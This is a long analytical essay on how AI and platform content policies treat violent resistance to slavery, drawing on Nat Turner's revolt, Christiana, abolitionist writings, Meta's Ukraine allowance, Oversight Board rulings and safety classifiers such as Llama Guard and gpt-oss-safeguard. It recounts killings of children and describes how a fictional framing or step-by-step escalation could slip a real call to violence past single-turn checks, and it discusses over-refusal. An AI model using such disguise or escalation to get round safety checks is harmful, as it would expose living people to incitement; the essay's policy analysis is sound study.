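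The lawyer Thomas Gray interviewed Turner in jail and published a pamphlet, *The Confessions of Nat Turner* (1831). Gray wrote it to sell, and its wording may not be Turner's. It describes an agreement to spare nobody, whatever their age or sex, until the rebels had gathered enough weapons and men. Two rebels went back to the first house to kill an infant they had left asleep in a cradle. At another farm, the rebels killed ten children.

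Turner's cause was at least as just as Parker's. He and his companions were enslaved, their enslavers held them by force, and no court would free them. Under Locke's account of slavery as a continuing war, they did not have to wait for a particular attack. This does not show that they were entitled to kill whomever they chose, because people who have every right to fight can still wrong those they kill.

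The usual excuse for killing everyone in a house is that survivors would raise the alarm. That could be a serious argument for killing an adult or an older child, since the rebels had nowhere to keep prisoners and faced death if anyone warned the militia. But it concerns only whether the killing was necessary, not whether the victim had done anything to become liable to defensive force, and it fails for an infant, who could not warn anyone. A newspaper report after Turner's capture said instead that the rebels meant the first killings to spread terror and would have spared women and children later. If so, they killed the children to frighten others, which is even harder to defend.

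The attack on the first house also shows the danger of choosing targets by legal role. The rebels killed Putnam Moore there, a boy of about nine who owned Turner under Virginia law but had done nothing to keep him captive. A rule that permitted force against "slaveholders" would include the boy, while one that permitted it against people who hold others by force would not. Sex is also a poor guide, since Elizabeth Jones owned Lydia in *State v. Mann* and some white women whipped the people they enslaved.

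### Individual defense or war

Philosophers disagree about whether collective violence needs its own moral rules. Jeff McMahan argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that the moral principles of individual self-defense also govern war. In his view, a person becomes a legitimate target by being responsible for an unjust threat. Someone who takes up arms for a just cause and threatens only wrongdoers does not become one. A slave catcher would therefore have no right to shoot a rebel who was trying to free captives.

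Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), treats war as a distinct activity between organized groups. He judges whether a war is just separately from whether it is fought justly. Soldiers on both sides may attack one another, even if one side started the war unjustly, but neither side may deliberately attack civilians. If a slave revolt counts as a war, the rebels gain the right to attack armed enemies by surprise, even in their sleep, but those enemies gain an equal right to fight back.

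The table applies both views to people like those at Christiana and in Southampton County. It assumes that the resisters' cause is just and that the conflict is organized enough for Walzer's rules to apply.

| Person | Individual defense | War |
|---|---|---|
| An armed slave catcher making a seizure | May be a target; has no right to fight back | May be a target; may fight back |
| A member of a slave patrol, asleep at home | A target only if killing him is necessary to end a threat | May be a target as a fighter |
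| An attacker who is helpless | No longer a target | No longer a target |
| An adult relative who helps to hold captives but does not fight | May be a target, depending on what she does | Probably protected as a civilian |
| A child who holds legal title | Never a target on that ground | Protected as a civilian |

Both views condemn killing Putnam Moore and killing Gorsuch once he was helpless. They disagree about the rights of the people enforcing slavery. Walzer's equality between soldiers seems wrong in this case, because it would give a slave catcher the same right to kill as the person he was trying to enslave. Denying that slave catching is war would avoid this problem, but the rebels would then also lose the broader permission to attack sleeping patrollers.

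McMahan's view has a different weakness, which the philosopher Seth Lazar calls the responsibility dilemma. If a small contribution to an unjust threat is enough to make someone liable, many civilians become targets, perhaps including a storekeeper who sold chains. If liability requires a large contribution, many armed people are not liable, such as a frightened bystander whom a marshal ordered to join the hunt, and the rebels could hardly fight at all. McMahan can answer that necessity and proportionality still protect people with little responsibility, but rebels would then have to make fine judgments about strangers in the middle of a fight.

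The individual view fits Parker's stand fairly well, because he could see who was threatening whom. The war view better fits a long revolt, in which nobody could investigate each opponent. Without settling the dispute, a policy writer can adopt the rule both views share, that a just cause does not permit attacks on children or helpless people.

### "Terrorism" and "extremist agendas"

Policy terms such as "terrorism" can hide the difference between why rebels fight and whom they attack. In OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, the red-line principle that bars models from facilitating forced labor also bars them from facilitating terrorism. OpenAI does not define terrorism there or say whether resisting forced labor could ever count as terrorism. A model could therefore treat both slavery and an armed revolt against it as severe harms.

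Terrorism is often defined by its method, as violence against civilians meant to spread fear. That definition would include at least part of Turner's revolt, if the report about his intentions was accurate. It would exclude Christiana, where the resisters fought armed men who had come to seize people. The definition distinguishes the two cases without considering whether the cause was just.

A definition based on official labels works much less well. Ethiopia's government designated the Tigray People's Liberation Front a terrorist organization in May 2021, while fighting a civil war against it. Governments can have good grounds for such designations, but they also have an interest in applying them to their enemies. Virginia's government would surely have applied one to Turner in 1831, and in 1851 the federal government charged Hanway with treason for refusing to help a slave catcher. A model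 that followed official labels from the period would give answers that favor slavery's enforcers in both cases.

The meaning of "extremist" is even less stable, because the word often describes how far a view is from current opinion. Thaddeus Stevens, who represented Lancaster County in Congress, denounced every form of slavery in 1851. The local history describes him as far ahead of his party, and even ten years later Congress voted overwhelmingly that states could not obstruct the Fugitive Slave Act. In October 1850, residents near Christiana had already resolved to shelter and feed fugitives "in opposition to the law". By the standards of Congress, Stevens and these residents held extreme views. A policy against "violent extremism" or "extremist agendas that promote violence" would not cover them unless they promoted violence, but it could cover a writer who praised Parker.

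Companies have good reason not to add an exception for just causes. Nearly every violent group claims its cause is just, and reviewers would have to judge conflicts all over the world. They would sometimes be wrong, and governments would press them to take particular sides. But even without an exception, judgments about the cause still affect decisions. If the policy defines neither the methods it forbids nor the groups it covers, the model or reviewer has to decide who seems extremist, and is likely to rely on what most people now think of the group.

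### Meta's allowance for Ukrainians

Meta made such a judgment openly during Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On March 10, 2022, Reuters reported that the company would let users in some countries call for violence against Russians and Russian soldiers in the context of the invasion. According to internal emails cited in *Facebook allows war posts urging violence against Russian invaders* (Vengattil and Culliford, 2022), this was a temporary change to the hate speech policy, and Meta would also allow some calls for the death of Russian President Vladimir Putin or Belarusian President Alexander Lukashenko.

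One email, quoted in a Cato Institute comment to the Oversight Board, described two categories of permitted speech. Users could direct violent speech at Russian soldiers, "EXCEPT prisoners of war", and at "Russians" if the context was clearly the invasion, for example because the post mentioned self-defense. The first category is defined by role and excludes those who can no longer fight, but the second is defined by nationality, so a careless reader could take it to include civilians.

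Meta said it did not mean that. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it gave "death to the Russian invaders" as an example of what it would allow and said it would still remove credible calls for violence against Russian civilians. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the allowance as protecting people's "right to speech as an expression of self-defense", according to CBS News' *Facebook allows posts calling for violence against "Russian invaders"*. He argued that the ordinary rules would have forced Meta to remove posts in which Ukrainians expressed resistance and fury at an invading army. Russian prosecutors asked a court to declare Meta an extremist organization, which illustrates that the label "extremist" is a poor guide to who is in the right.

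Within days, Meta narrowed the allowance. In a post to employees on March 13, Clegg wrote that moderators should never read it as condoning violence against Russians in general. He also ruled out calls for the death of any head of state (Vengattil, 2022, *Meta narrows guidance to prohibit calls for death of a head of state*, Reuters). The revised policy applied only in Ukraine and only to speech about the invasion, according to Fortune (2022).

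This allowance is the closest platform precedent for treating a call to collective violence as self-defense. The invasion counted as a continuing threat, so Ukrainians did not have to show that a particular soldier was about to attack them. Captivity counts the same way in the argument that an enslaver is always attacking the person he holds. A similar allowance would permit "death to the slave catchers" where they were operating, but not calls to kill their families or any slave catchers who had been captured.

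The precedent is limited because Meta changed its rules for one war, by internal email, and could withdraw the change at any time. Meta had also chosen a side, and a company choosing a side in 1851 might have seen Gorsuch as a citizen carrying out the law and Parker as the aggressor, since Parker's side had defied a federal officer.

The Cato Institute accepts that Clegg's justification was compelling for Ukraine but argues that it will not work for wars in which neither side is clearly right. It recommends that platforms judge how each side fights and apply the same rules to everyone, removing calls to kill civilians or prisoners but tolerating other violent wartime speech. Applied to slavery, that approach would protect Parker's supporters and prohibit calls to kill children. But it would also tolerate threats by armed slave catchers, which is a serious drawback of neutrality in a conflict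 where one side is enslaving the other.

Banning all violent speech also has a downside. The Cato Institute cites the crowdfunding platform Patreon, which removed a Ukrainian charity's page under its ban on fundraising for harmful or illegal activities. The charity bought protective equipment and ammunition for soldiers. The removal may have prevented some harm by Ukrainians, but probably also made it easier for Russian forces to harm them.

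### What the Oversight Board decided

Meta asked the Oversight Board for advice on its Ukraine policies but withdrew the request in late April 2022, citing "ongoing safety and security concerns". The Board said it was disappointed and that the request raised important issues, according to Al Arabiya's *Meta withdraws Ukraine war content policy guidance* (2022). Because of the withdrawal, the Board never ruled on the allowance, but it addressed related questions in three other cases.

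The first concerned Ethiopia's civil war. An official Tigrayan page urged federal soldiers to turn their guns on the prime minister's group and warned that soldiers who did not surrender would die. Meta removed the post after two days. The Oversight Board upheld the removal in *Tigray Communication Affairs Bureau* (2022) because the page had wide reach, the speaker had authority over armed forces, and both sides had committed abuses. The Board also noted that observers had accused Meta of treating Ukraine differently from other conflicts, and found that the company lacked a principled and transparent framework for wartime speech.

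The second case was more favorable to resistance. A user in Latvia compared Russian soldiers in Ukraine to Nazis and quoted a Soviet war poem with the line "kill the fascist". The Oversight Board's *Russian poem* (2022) overturned Meta's removal of the post. The Board read the post mainly as a warning about cycles of violence, and found that it targeted soldiers as combatants, not because of their nationality. It added that international law permits attacks on active combatants and self-defense against invasion. It reasoned that speech urging lawful violence raises different considerations and needs separate examination. The Board urged Meta to revise its policies to account for unlawful military intervention.

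That reasoning could help people resisting slavery only if someone first decides that their violence is lawful. The Board could rely on a UN General Assembly resolution condemning the invasion of Ukraine. Parker had no comparable ruling in his favor, and a federal statute supported Gorsuch.

The third case concerned Sudan, where the army was at war with a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces. A user who apparently supported the army posted instructions for making and throwing a Molotov cocktail. The Oversight Board's *Weapons Post Linked to Sudan's Conflict* (2024) upheld Meta's removal of the post. The Board found that Meta does not consider self-defense when it applies its rules on weapons instructions in armed conflicts, and that Meta had not disclosed this in its public rules. The Board called the practice "a sensible approach" because it protects civilians, but asked Meta to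 state it publicly.

The finding about unstated practice covers only weapons instructions, so it does not rule out a self-defense exception for other calls to resist in a war. However, the Board also wrote that Meta should prohibit "credible threats regardless of the target", which is hard to reconcile with its earlier request that Meta consider whether an invasion was unlawful. Under that rule, Meta would have to remove a credible threat against an invading army even if fighting that army was lawful.

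In the Sudan case, Meta also explained to the Board its exception for threats against violent actors. Users may call for violence against groups Meta has designated as dangerous, and may make conditional threats against them, but may never state an intention to attack. If Meta had designated the Gap Gang, a neighbor could have written that someone should shoot its members, or that he would shoot them if they came to his house, but not that he was going to shoot them that night. Users would have had trouble relying on the exception because Meta does not publish its list of designated groups.

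## Describing, defending and urging resistance

Even if a killing was justified, a policy may still forbid some texts about it. In May 1854, a crowd in Boston tried to free Anthony Burns, whom the authorities were holding under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850. Someone killed James Batchelder, a truckman who was helping to guard him. A user could ask a chatbot for five different texts about violence like this:

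- a report of what happened
- a judgment on whether the killing was right
- an argument for one side
- a copy or imitation of an old call to arms
- a new call for living people to attack someone

A call to violence urges others to use force, rather than describing, explaining or judging it. A user plainly asks for one only when requesting a new call. But abolitionists often defended resistance and urged it in the same text, sometimes in the same paragraph.

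### Abolitionist claims of self-defense

Many free Black activists in the North wrote appeals to enslaved people. According to the National Humanities Center's *Free Blacks Address the Enslaved*, most encouraged them to run away, many urged group resistance, and a few advocated violence.

David Walker, a Boston clothes dealer whose father had been enslaved, published his *Appeal* in 1829. The minister Henry Highland Garnet reprinted it in 1848 in *Walker's Appeal, with a Brief Sketch of His Life*. Walker wrote that killing "a man, who is trying to kill you" does no more harm than drinking water when thirsty. Almost any self-defense exception would cover that claim.

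Walker made it while discussing a harder case. In August 1829, a slave trader named Gordon and two assistants were taking about sixty people through Kentucky, with the men in chains. The captives secretly filed through their irons, killed both assistants, beat Gordon with clubs and left him for dead. One of the captive women helped him onto a horse. He reached a plantation, and local people recaptured the whole group. Walker condemned the woman for saving Gordon and the men for failing to make sure he was dead.

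Under present law, the captives could use force to end their captivity. Killing Gordon as he lay beaten is harder to defend, because he was no longer fighting. Walker could answer that sixty people lost their freedom because he was spared. But the captives might have been able to chain Gordon with the irons they had just taken off, which would have made killing him unnecessary.

Garnet's own argument was closer to the ordinary law of self-defense, because under his plan the enslavers would be the first to use deadly force. In *An Address to the Slaves of the United States of America*, which he first read to a national convention in Buffalo, New York, in 1843, he advised enslaved people to tell their enslavers that they were determined to be free, to offer to work hard for pay, and to refuse to work without it. If the enslavers then started killing them, he wrote, the enslavers would be responsible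 for the consequences.

Garnet also argued that keeping people in slavery was as wrong as stealing their ancestors from Africa. So even if people born into slavery were never kidnapped themselves, he thought they could resist in any way that would have been just for their ancestors when the first kidnappers came.

A few days after Batchelder's death, Frederick Douglass set out the fullest argument in *Is it Right and Wise to Kill a Kidnapper* (1854). He began by arguing that society may imprison people who use their liberty to trample on others. He thought it could also take an aggressor's life, but only in the direst necessity and after trying every reasonable alternative. If the government fails to protect someone, Douglass argued, the "original right of self defence" allows that person and his friends to do what society could have done for him. He concluded that Batchelder had forfeited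 his right to live.

That reasoning would fit an exception that covers defense of others and treats the seizure of Burns as unlawful. But Douglass added that Batchelder's death was necessary "as a warning to others". Deterrence is a different and much broader justification, because it could support killing a slave catcher who had already given up, as long as his death frightened others.

### Where the writers urged action

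Walker gave his readers instructions as well as arguments. He told them that "if there is an attempt made by us, kill or be killed". He also told them never to try to win their freedom by force "until you see your way clear", and not to be afraid once that time came. He was calling on them to prepare for violence and wait, so a self-defense exception limited to immediate threats would not cover his instructions.

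He also warned white Americans that his people would "root some of them out of the very face of the earth", but promised friendship if they treated his people as men. Meta would treat even this conditional warning as a threat.

Garnet's position is harder to classify. He advised against "a revolution with the sword", partly because enslaved people were too few and the gospel opposed bloodshed. But he also wrote that there was little hope of freedom without bloodshed, praised Nat Turner, and told enslaved people to use every moral, intellectual and physical means that promised success. He ended by urging them to make "resistance" their motto and left them to decide what kind.

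Readers have often taken the address as a call to revolt. *Let Your Motto Be Resistance*, a short online biography of Garnet, describes it that way and quotes him as saying "Strike for your lives". Those words are not in the 1848 printing, whose text Garnet said he had slightly modified since the convention. A chatbot quoting a different version could therefore give a user a more violent text than the 1848 printing.

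The convention had to decide whether to adopt the address as its own. History News Network's *The Frederick Douglass Rival Who Shocked With His Call to 'Resist'* says there were seventy delegates. According to Garnet's preface, opponents objected that the address was warlike and encouraged insurrection, and that delegates who lived near the slave states would not dare to go home if the convention adopted it. The convention rejected it by a small majority. An introduction to a Chinese translation of Garnet's address says the margin was one vote, and adds that another convention, in Troy, New York, adopted a similar call four years later.

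The delegates' fears were reasonable, since white mobs had killed Black people who took no part in Turner's revolt. Their objections also show that someone could oppose slavery and still think a call to resist would do more harm than good. The delegates refused to adopt Garnet's address, but he still published it. A company could similarly let its chatbot reproduce a call to arms without presenting it as the chatbot's own view.

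Douglass's 1854 essay doesn't directly instruct anyone to kill, but it comes close to a call to violence when he turns from whether killing a kidnapper is right to whether it is wise. He argued that white people took submission as proof that Black people were fit only for slavery, and that nothing short of resistance could change their minds. This goes beyond judging Batchelder's killing, because whether such killings are wise is also a question about what to do next.

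Douglass had been blunter two years earlier, in his *Speech to the National Free Soil Convention* (1852), when he said the only way to make the Fugitive Slave Act a dead letter was to make "half a dozen or more dead kidnappers". The audience laughed and applauded, and the line may have been partly a joke, but it recommended killing people who were then alive.

Critics at the time also blamed speakers for violence. The *Rochester Daily American*, which Douglass quotes, called the abolitionists Wendell Phillips and Theodore Parker guiltier than the men who killed Batchelder, because the two had stirred up the crowd with speeches at Faneuil Hall. Douglass replied that no citizen of Rochester worthy of the name would hesitate to shoot someone to defend his own liberty. This defends the rescuers well but doesn't settle whether Phillips and Parker had urged people to kill.

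### Reporting, judging and arguing

The table shows how the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec and Ghosh and colleagues' AILuminate benchmark would probably treat each request. The table assumes the model does not classify resistance to slavery as an extremist agenda.

| Request | OpenAI, Model Spec | Ghosh and colleagues, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Report how Batchelder died | Allowed | Allowed |
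| Judge whether the killing was right | Allowed; balanced by default | Depends on the verdict and whose law applies |
| Argue that it was right | Allowed | Depends on whose law applies |
| Reproduce Garnet's address | Probably allowed | Probably allowed if the reply does not endorse a crime |
| Write a fictional speech like Garnet's | Allowed | Allowed if a character urges the violence |
| Urge living people to attack someone | Refused | Violation |

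Describing violent resistance is the easiest case. OpenAI restricts gore but allows it in historical contexts, so a chatbot need not hide how people died. The main limit is that the model may not give detailed, actionable steps for harming people, even in answer to historical questions. A chatbot could report that the captives in Kentucky filed through their irons and fired pistols, but it could not teach a user how to make a weapon.

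OpenAI says the model should generally present the relevant context on moral questions without taking a stance, but it makes an exception for fundamental human rights violations. It gives "Should slavery be legal?" as an example of a question that needs a clear answer. A chatbot asked about Batchelder should therefore say plainly that slavery was wrong. It could then set out the arguments about the killing, including those about whether the crowd could have freed Burns without killing anyone.

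A balanced answer of this kind could still mislead. If the chatbot gave the slave catcher's warrant and the captive's freedom equal weight, it would undercut its own statement that slavery was wrong. OpenAI warns against false neutrality where there is no valid opposing view. It would be better to treat the injustice of the seizure as settled and leave open whether force was necessary and proportionate.

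The user can also ask for one side only. OpenAI says the model should generally write arguments from any point on a spectrum of opinion, and approves a reply that argues Stalin was a good leader. This suggests that a model could also defend the people who tried to free Burns. But the example offers only limited support for an essay that defends a killing, because the approved reply discusses achievements such as industrialization and notes that the regime killed millions, without arguing that the killings were right.

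OpenAI's guideline that no topic is off limits gives the student more support. The model should not avoid a subject merely because it is sensitive, since refusing to discuss it can favor the status quo. But a guideline cannot override a root-level ban, so this one would not help if the model had already decided that the essay promoted extremism.

### When praise becomes endorsement

Endorsing violence means approving of it in one's own voice. A chatbot that reports that Garnet called Turner "patriotic" has endorsed nothing. If it calls Turner brave, it praises him but can still condemn the killing of children. If it writes that he was right to have everyone in the first house killed, it endorses those killings.

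By this standard, an essay arguing that the crowd was right to kill Batchelder endorses violence, even if it urges nobody to act and is labeled "historical analysis." Whether the endorsement breaks a rule depends on what the rule forbids people to endorse.

Whether the killing was legal matters under Ghosh and colleagues' lawfulness test. Under OpenAI's ban on extremist agendas, approving of one rescue differs from supporting an agenda, but a user who asked for a manifesto calling for the death of every slaveholder would come much closer to violating the ban. The ban also covers praise, which is broader than endorsement, so a model that classified Turner's revolt as extremist might refuse even to call Turner brave.

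An argument written at a user's request may not express the chatbot's own view. The chatbot can make this clear by opening with a phrase such as "Douglass's defenders would argue". That should help under a rule against endorsement, but a disclaimer makes no difference in OpenAI's ISIS example, because the pamphlet could still recruit people.

### Copies, translations and fiction

A teacher might paste Garnet's address into a chatbot and ask for a simpler version to use in class. OpenAI's rule on transforming content should allow this even if the model classifies the text as sensitive. The rule lets the model translate, summarize, paraphrase or correct material that the user supplies, because the user already has it and the added risk is small.

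Under this exception, the model may not add new disallowed content, fill in missing parts or improve instructions for causing harm. The user must also supply the text, not just a title or link. The exception therefore would not cover a teacher who asked only for "Garnet's speech", and the model could provide the speech only if it were permitted anyway. The model should probably treat it as permitted, given the historical context and Garnet's advice against armed revolution.

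Parts of Walker's *Appeal* could also conflict with rules against hateful content. Walker called white people unjust and bloodthirsty and raised a "suspicion" about whether they were as good by nature as Black people. He was answering Thomas Jefferson, who had used the same word in suggesting that Black people were inferior. OpenAI forbids hateful content about racial groups but allows it in critical or educational contexts. A chatbot could therefore quote Walker's passage and explain his reply to Jefferson, but it should not write new insults about white people in his style.

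In OpenAI's example of quoting propaganda, the approved reply identifies a slogan as extremist propaganda and explains why it is harmful. That context suits a Nazi slogan, but using it to teach Walker would put an attack on slavery in the same category as an attack on a persecuted minority. The model should instead explain who Walker was addressing and why, without assuming that he was an extremist.

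OpenAI says the model should help with creative work without imposing an objective point of view, and the AILuminate guidance gives fictional characters more latitude than the chatbot. A student could therefore ask for a scene in which a delegate at Buffalo urges enslaved people to rise up, and the delegate wouldn't have to present the enslavers' side.

A story can also disguise a real call to violence. For example, a "character" might name a living factory owner, give his address and urge the workers to burn down his house. Calling this fiction would not protect the owner. OpenAI already treats disallowed content written backwards or in code as if the model had written it plainly, and the same reasoning should apply here.

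Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark, AILuminate, tests only one prompt and one reply at a time. This matters for such cases because a user could ask for a speech set in 1843, then ask the chatbot to move it to the present, and then to add a real name. Each step might look small, and the benchmark would not show whether a chatbot detected where the requests were leading.

### Calls whose targets are long dead

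The best argument for allowing old calls to violence is that nobody can now act on them as intended. The enslavers Walker threatened are dead, as are the people he urged to fight, so reproducing his words cannot endanger any of them. Reading the words can also help people understand why he frightened enslavers, which a summary might fail to convey.

But all three writers used past violence to make a point to their contemporaries, and an enslaver reading them would have understood the warning. Walker quoted the Declaration of Independence on the duty to throw off a despotic government, and asked white Americans whether they understood their own language. He also praised Haiti, where enslaved people had won their freedom by force. Garnet cited the American revolutionaries' cry of "Liberty or Death", and Douglass wrote about Bunker Hill.

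Officials took Walker seriously. According to Garnet's biography of him, the governor of Georgia asked the mayor of Boston to suppress the *Appeal*, and the mayor answered that he had neither the power nor the wish to. A group of Georgians reportedly offered a thousand dollars for Walker's head.

Meta's rule on coded threats addresses the modern version of this problem by requiring a signal from the context as well as the historical reference. For example, someone might write "Remember Southampton" on a local judge's page, referring to the county where Turner led his revolt. Meta could remove the post if the judge reported it. A teacher could use the same words to announce a lesson without threatening anyone.

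Requiring both signals is sensible, because removing posts for a historical reference alone would take down a lot of ordinary discussion of history. The rule can still lead to mistakes, because a report from the supposed target can count as the contextual signal even if violence is unlikely. Reviewers would have to judge carefully whether the post was really a threat.

A chatbot usually has less context than a platform and may be unable to tell whether the student will hand in an essay about Turner or send it to a judge. OpenAI recognizes that some misuse depends on what people do with a text afterwards, and leaves much of that to its usage policies and other safeguards. Refusing every essay about Turner would do little to prevent coded threats, since anyone can type "Remember Southampton" without help. A chatbot should refuse when the user mentions a living target or says the text is meant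 to frighten someone.

### New calls aimed at living people

Exceptions for historical and fictional content mostly don't cover requests for content that urges living people to commit violence. OpenAI and Meta generally ban such content, and neither company has a general exception for a just cause.

This is a real drawback. A chatbot following these rules in 1829 would have refused to help Walker write parts of the *Appeal* while slavery still existed, but it could help students study the work now that the danger has passed. Someone who thinks Walker was right has reason to object to a policy that would have denied him help when it mattered most.

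The risks to other people are still a good reason for caution. A user writing from a safe country might urge workers in a forced-labor camp to attack their guards without knowing how many guards there are or whether the workers could escape. The workers would bear the consequences, as the border delegates feared they would if the convention adopted Garnet's address. A chatbot also lacks this knowledge, and it could write such calls for many users at once.

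The AI could still help the user oppose the camp by writing an article describing the abuses, an appeal to a government or an argument that the workers have a right to be free. But even a peaceful message might violate OpenAI's separate ban on content designed to manipulate the political views of a specific group. Garnet addressed enslaved people directly and appealed to their feelings as husbands and parents. A modern version aimed at one ethnic group of workers might break that rule, while an appeal to the general public would be safer.

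### Questions from a person in forced labor

A person held in forced labor today might ask, "What force may I use if he tries to stop me leaving?" She is asking about her legal position, not for a call to violence or a plan of attack. A refusal could leave her without information she has no other safe way to get.

OpenAI allows the model to provide legal information without giving definitive advice. The model could usefully explain that self-defense law generally permits necessary and proportionate force against an unlawful threat, and that the rules on timing and deadly force vary by place. It could add that some legal systems treat confinement itself as unlawful force, and that some give trafficking victims a separate defense, as Wisconsin did in Chrystul Kizer's case. The model should also say that it is not a lawyer and suggest ways to reach one.

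When a user is in forced labor, her safety should come first. OpenAI wants the model to suggest precautions without taking over. In its example about a stranger outside a user's home, the model should not claim to be contacting the police itself. That restraint is important here because an unexpected police visit could put her in more danger if her captor has friends among the officers or she fears deportation. The model could ask whether she can talk safely and mention anti-trafficking organizations as well as the police.

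The wording of her question could change the answer. OpenAI says the model should assume good intentions when a request is unclear, and should never ask about the user's intentions to decide whether to refuse. The model should still be allowed to ask whether she is in danger, because that question has a different purpose from deciding whether to refuse. But if she wrote that she planned to stab her captor that night and asked for help, the model would probably have to refuse to help with the attack, even if a court might later accept her claim of self-defense.

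When someone asks for prohibited help toward a permissible goal, OpenAI wants the model to decline that help and suggest another way to reach the goal. Getting free is plainly a permissible goal, so the model could help her think about whom she trusts, how to contact outside help and whether there is a safe place to go, while leaving out instructions for injuring a guard.

In OpenAI's example, the approved reply to a user who says "I want to shoot someone" suggests talking to a trusted person or seeking professional support if the user feels angry or overwhelmed. That may calm someone who has lost his temper with a neighbor, but it would be a poor guide for answering a woman whose captor has locked her in, because she needs to know how to get out and who can help her.

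## How models and classifiers apply the wording

If a woman in forced labor asks a chatbot what force she may use, a safety classifier could block her message before it reaches the chatbot, or block the reply before it reaches her. A self-defense exception helps her only if both the chatbot and the classifier apply it.

### Learned categories and written policies

Meta's Llama Guard is a classifier that learned its categories from labeled examples. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) explains that the developers took opening messages from conversations Anthropic had collected and generated replies with a Llama model. Meta's in-house testers then marked each message and reply as safe or unsafe and gave the unsafe ones a category, such as "Violence & Hate" or "Criminal Planning". The developers trained a small language model on about three quarters of the resulting 13,997 labeled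 pairs and kept the rest for testing.

Llama Guard receives the list of categories with a short description of each, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's reply. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any categories violated.

The violence category covers statements that "encourage or could help people plan or engage in violence". It doesn't mention self-defense or the law. Read literally, it doesn't cover an essay arguing that a fugitive was right to strike a slave catcher, because the essay neither urges violence nor helps anyone plan it. But the categories for guns and for criminal planning also cover statements that "condone" specific crimes. The essay could fall under one of those if the classifier treated the resistance as a crime, and the descriptions don't specify which law applies.

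An unwritten exception can be lost during labeling. Even if Meta's testers all thought self-defense was acceptable, Llama Guard could learn that only from examples of defensive violence that they had marked safe. Inan and colleagues report 1,750 user messages in the violence and hate category but do not say how many messages in the whole set concerned self-defense. If there were only a few, the model would have learned little about it.

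A company using Llama Guard can add an exception to the category description, because the model receives that text each time it classifies a message. The developers trained the model to respond to changes in the category list by sometimes deleting the category an example violated and relabeling the example "safe". This teaches the model to ignore a missing category, which is easier than applying an exception within a category that remains. The developers also report some success with new policies without retraining, but they did not test a self-defense exception.

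OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a classifier that takes a developer's written policy and the text to judge, then writes out its reasoning and returns a label. OpenAI points out that a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer the rule from labeled examples. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer can change the rule by editing the policy.

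A model may also fail to apply an unwritten exception. If the policy bans promoting "any act of violence", the model might apply the ban to the student's essay because the policy contains no written exception, or it might not classify defending a fugitive as promoting violence. Both readings are defensible, and the company would not have chosen between them.

The model's written reasoning makes such choices easier to see, but it is not fully reliable. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain language that does not reflect the policy the model was asked to interpret. A reviewer who reads in the reasoning that "the policy permits self-defense" should check that claim against the policy's text.

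A company can combine the two designs. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content and then has an internal model called Safety Reasoner judge it against a detailed policy. If a company handled violence this way, the small classifier could flag every essay about killing slave catchers without harm, as long as the second model made the decision. A company that skipped the second step to save money would no longer be applying the exception.

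### OpenAI's advice on writing policies

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with the online safety group ROOST, recommends dividing a policy into instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. The template has four to six short examples, which should be close to the boundary between violating and non-violating content, with some on each side. The guide advises against words like "generally" and "usually". It also recommends stating which rule takes precedence when rules conflict and sending ambiguous cases to a human reviewer.

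Meta's *Violence and incitement* standard does not specify which of its rules takes precedence when they conflict. Adding one sentence that does would settle whether a classifier should allow a fugitive's warning to a marshal that he will fight.

The guide's advice on length makes detailed exceptions harder to write. OpenAI says the model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, but early testing suggests that 400 to 600 tokens work best. Definitions of imminence, necessity and proportionality could take up most of those few hundred words. Self-defense could go in a separate policy, but OpenAI found that each added policy slightly reduces accuracy.

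The guide also suggests asking the model for a brief rationale that cites the rules it used. For a borderline essay, the rationale would show whether the model had rejected the exception or never considered it.

### What the published scores measure

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on one internal dataset and two public ones. In the internal test, the model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if the model was right about all of them. The public tests used an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that violate the policy with the share of violating items the model catches.

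| Model | Internal test, accuracy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The internal scores understate how often a model judges a single policy correctly. A model that judged each of five unrelated policies correctly 86% of the time would get all five right only about 47% of the time. Still, the results give no reason to assume that a classifier will apply a subtle exception correctly. OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, but a company is unlikely to have that many labeled examples about resistance to slavery.

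Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares gpt-oss-safeguard, later versions of Llama Guard and other classifiers on 7,232 user prompts. Of these, 5,083 came from ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a chatbot, only about 7% of which are toxic. Another 1,699 came from WildGuardTest. The remaining 450 came from XSTest, which tests for over-refusal, or refusing requests that a policy permits. XSTest includes 250 safe prompts containing words that often appear in unsafe ones.

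The comparison covers only prompts, so a classifier could do well on it and still block the student's finished essay after allowing the request. Because neither OpenAI nor Artificial Analysis gives separate results for defensive violence, a classifier that flagged every defense of a fugitive might still score almost as well overall.

Differences in the scores could also come from the policies. Artificial Analysis ran Llama Guard with its built-in categories but wrote a new policy for gpt-oss-safeguard. That policy treats opinion, fiction, and sensitive topics raised for purposes such as education or "defense" as safe, so the student's request should pass. But it prohibits helping with criminal activity and lists both "trafficking" and "evading law enforcement" as examples. Requests for help catching a fugitive or hiding one from a marshal could therefore both violate the same line of the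 policy.

### Whether chatbots follow their developers' rules

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked whether chatbots follow the behavior specifications their developers publish. They split documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements, used GPT-4.1 to write 20 test prompts for each, and collected answers from 16 models. Other models then judged whether each answer followed the statement.

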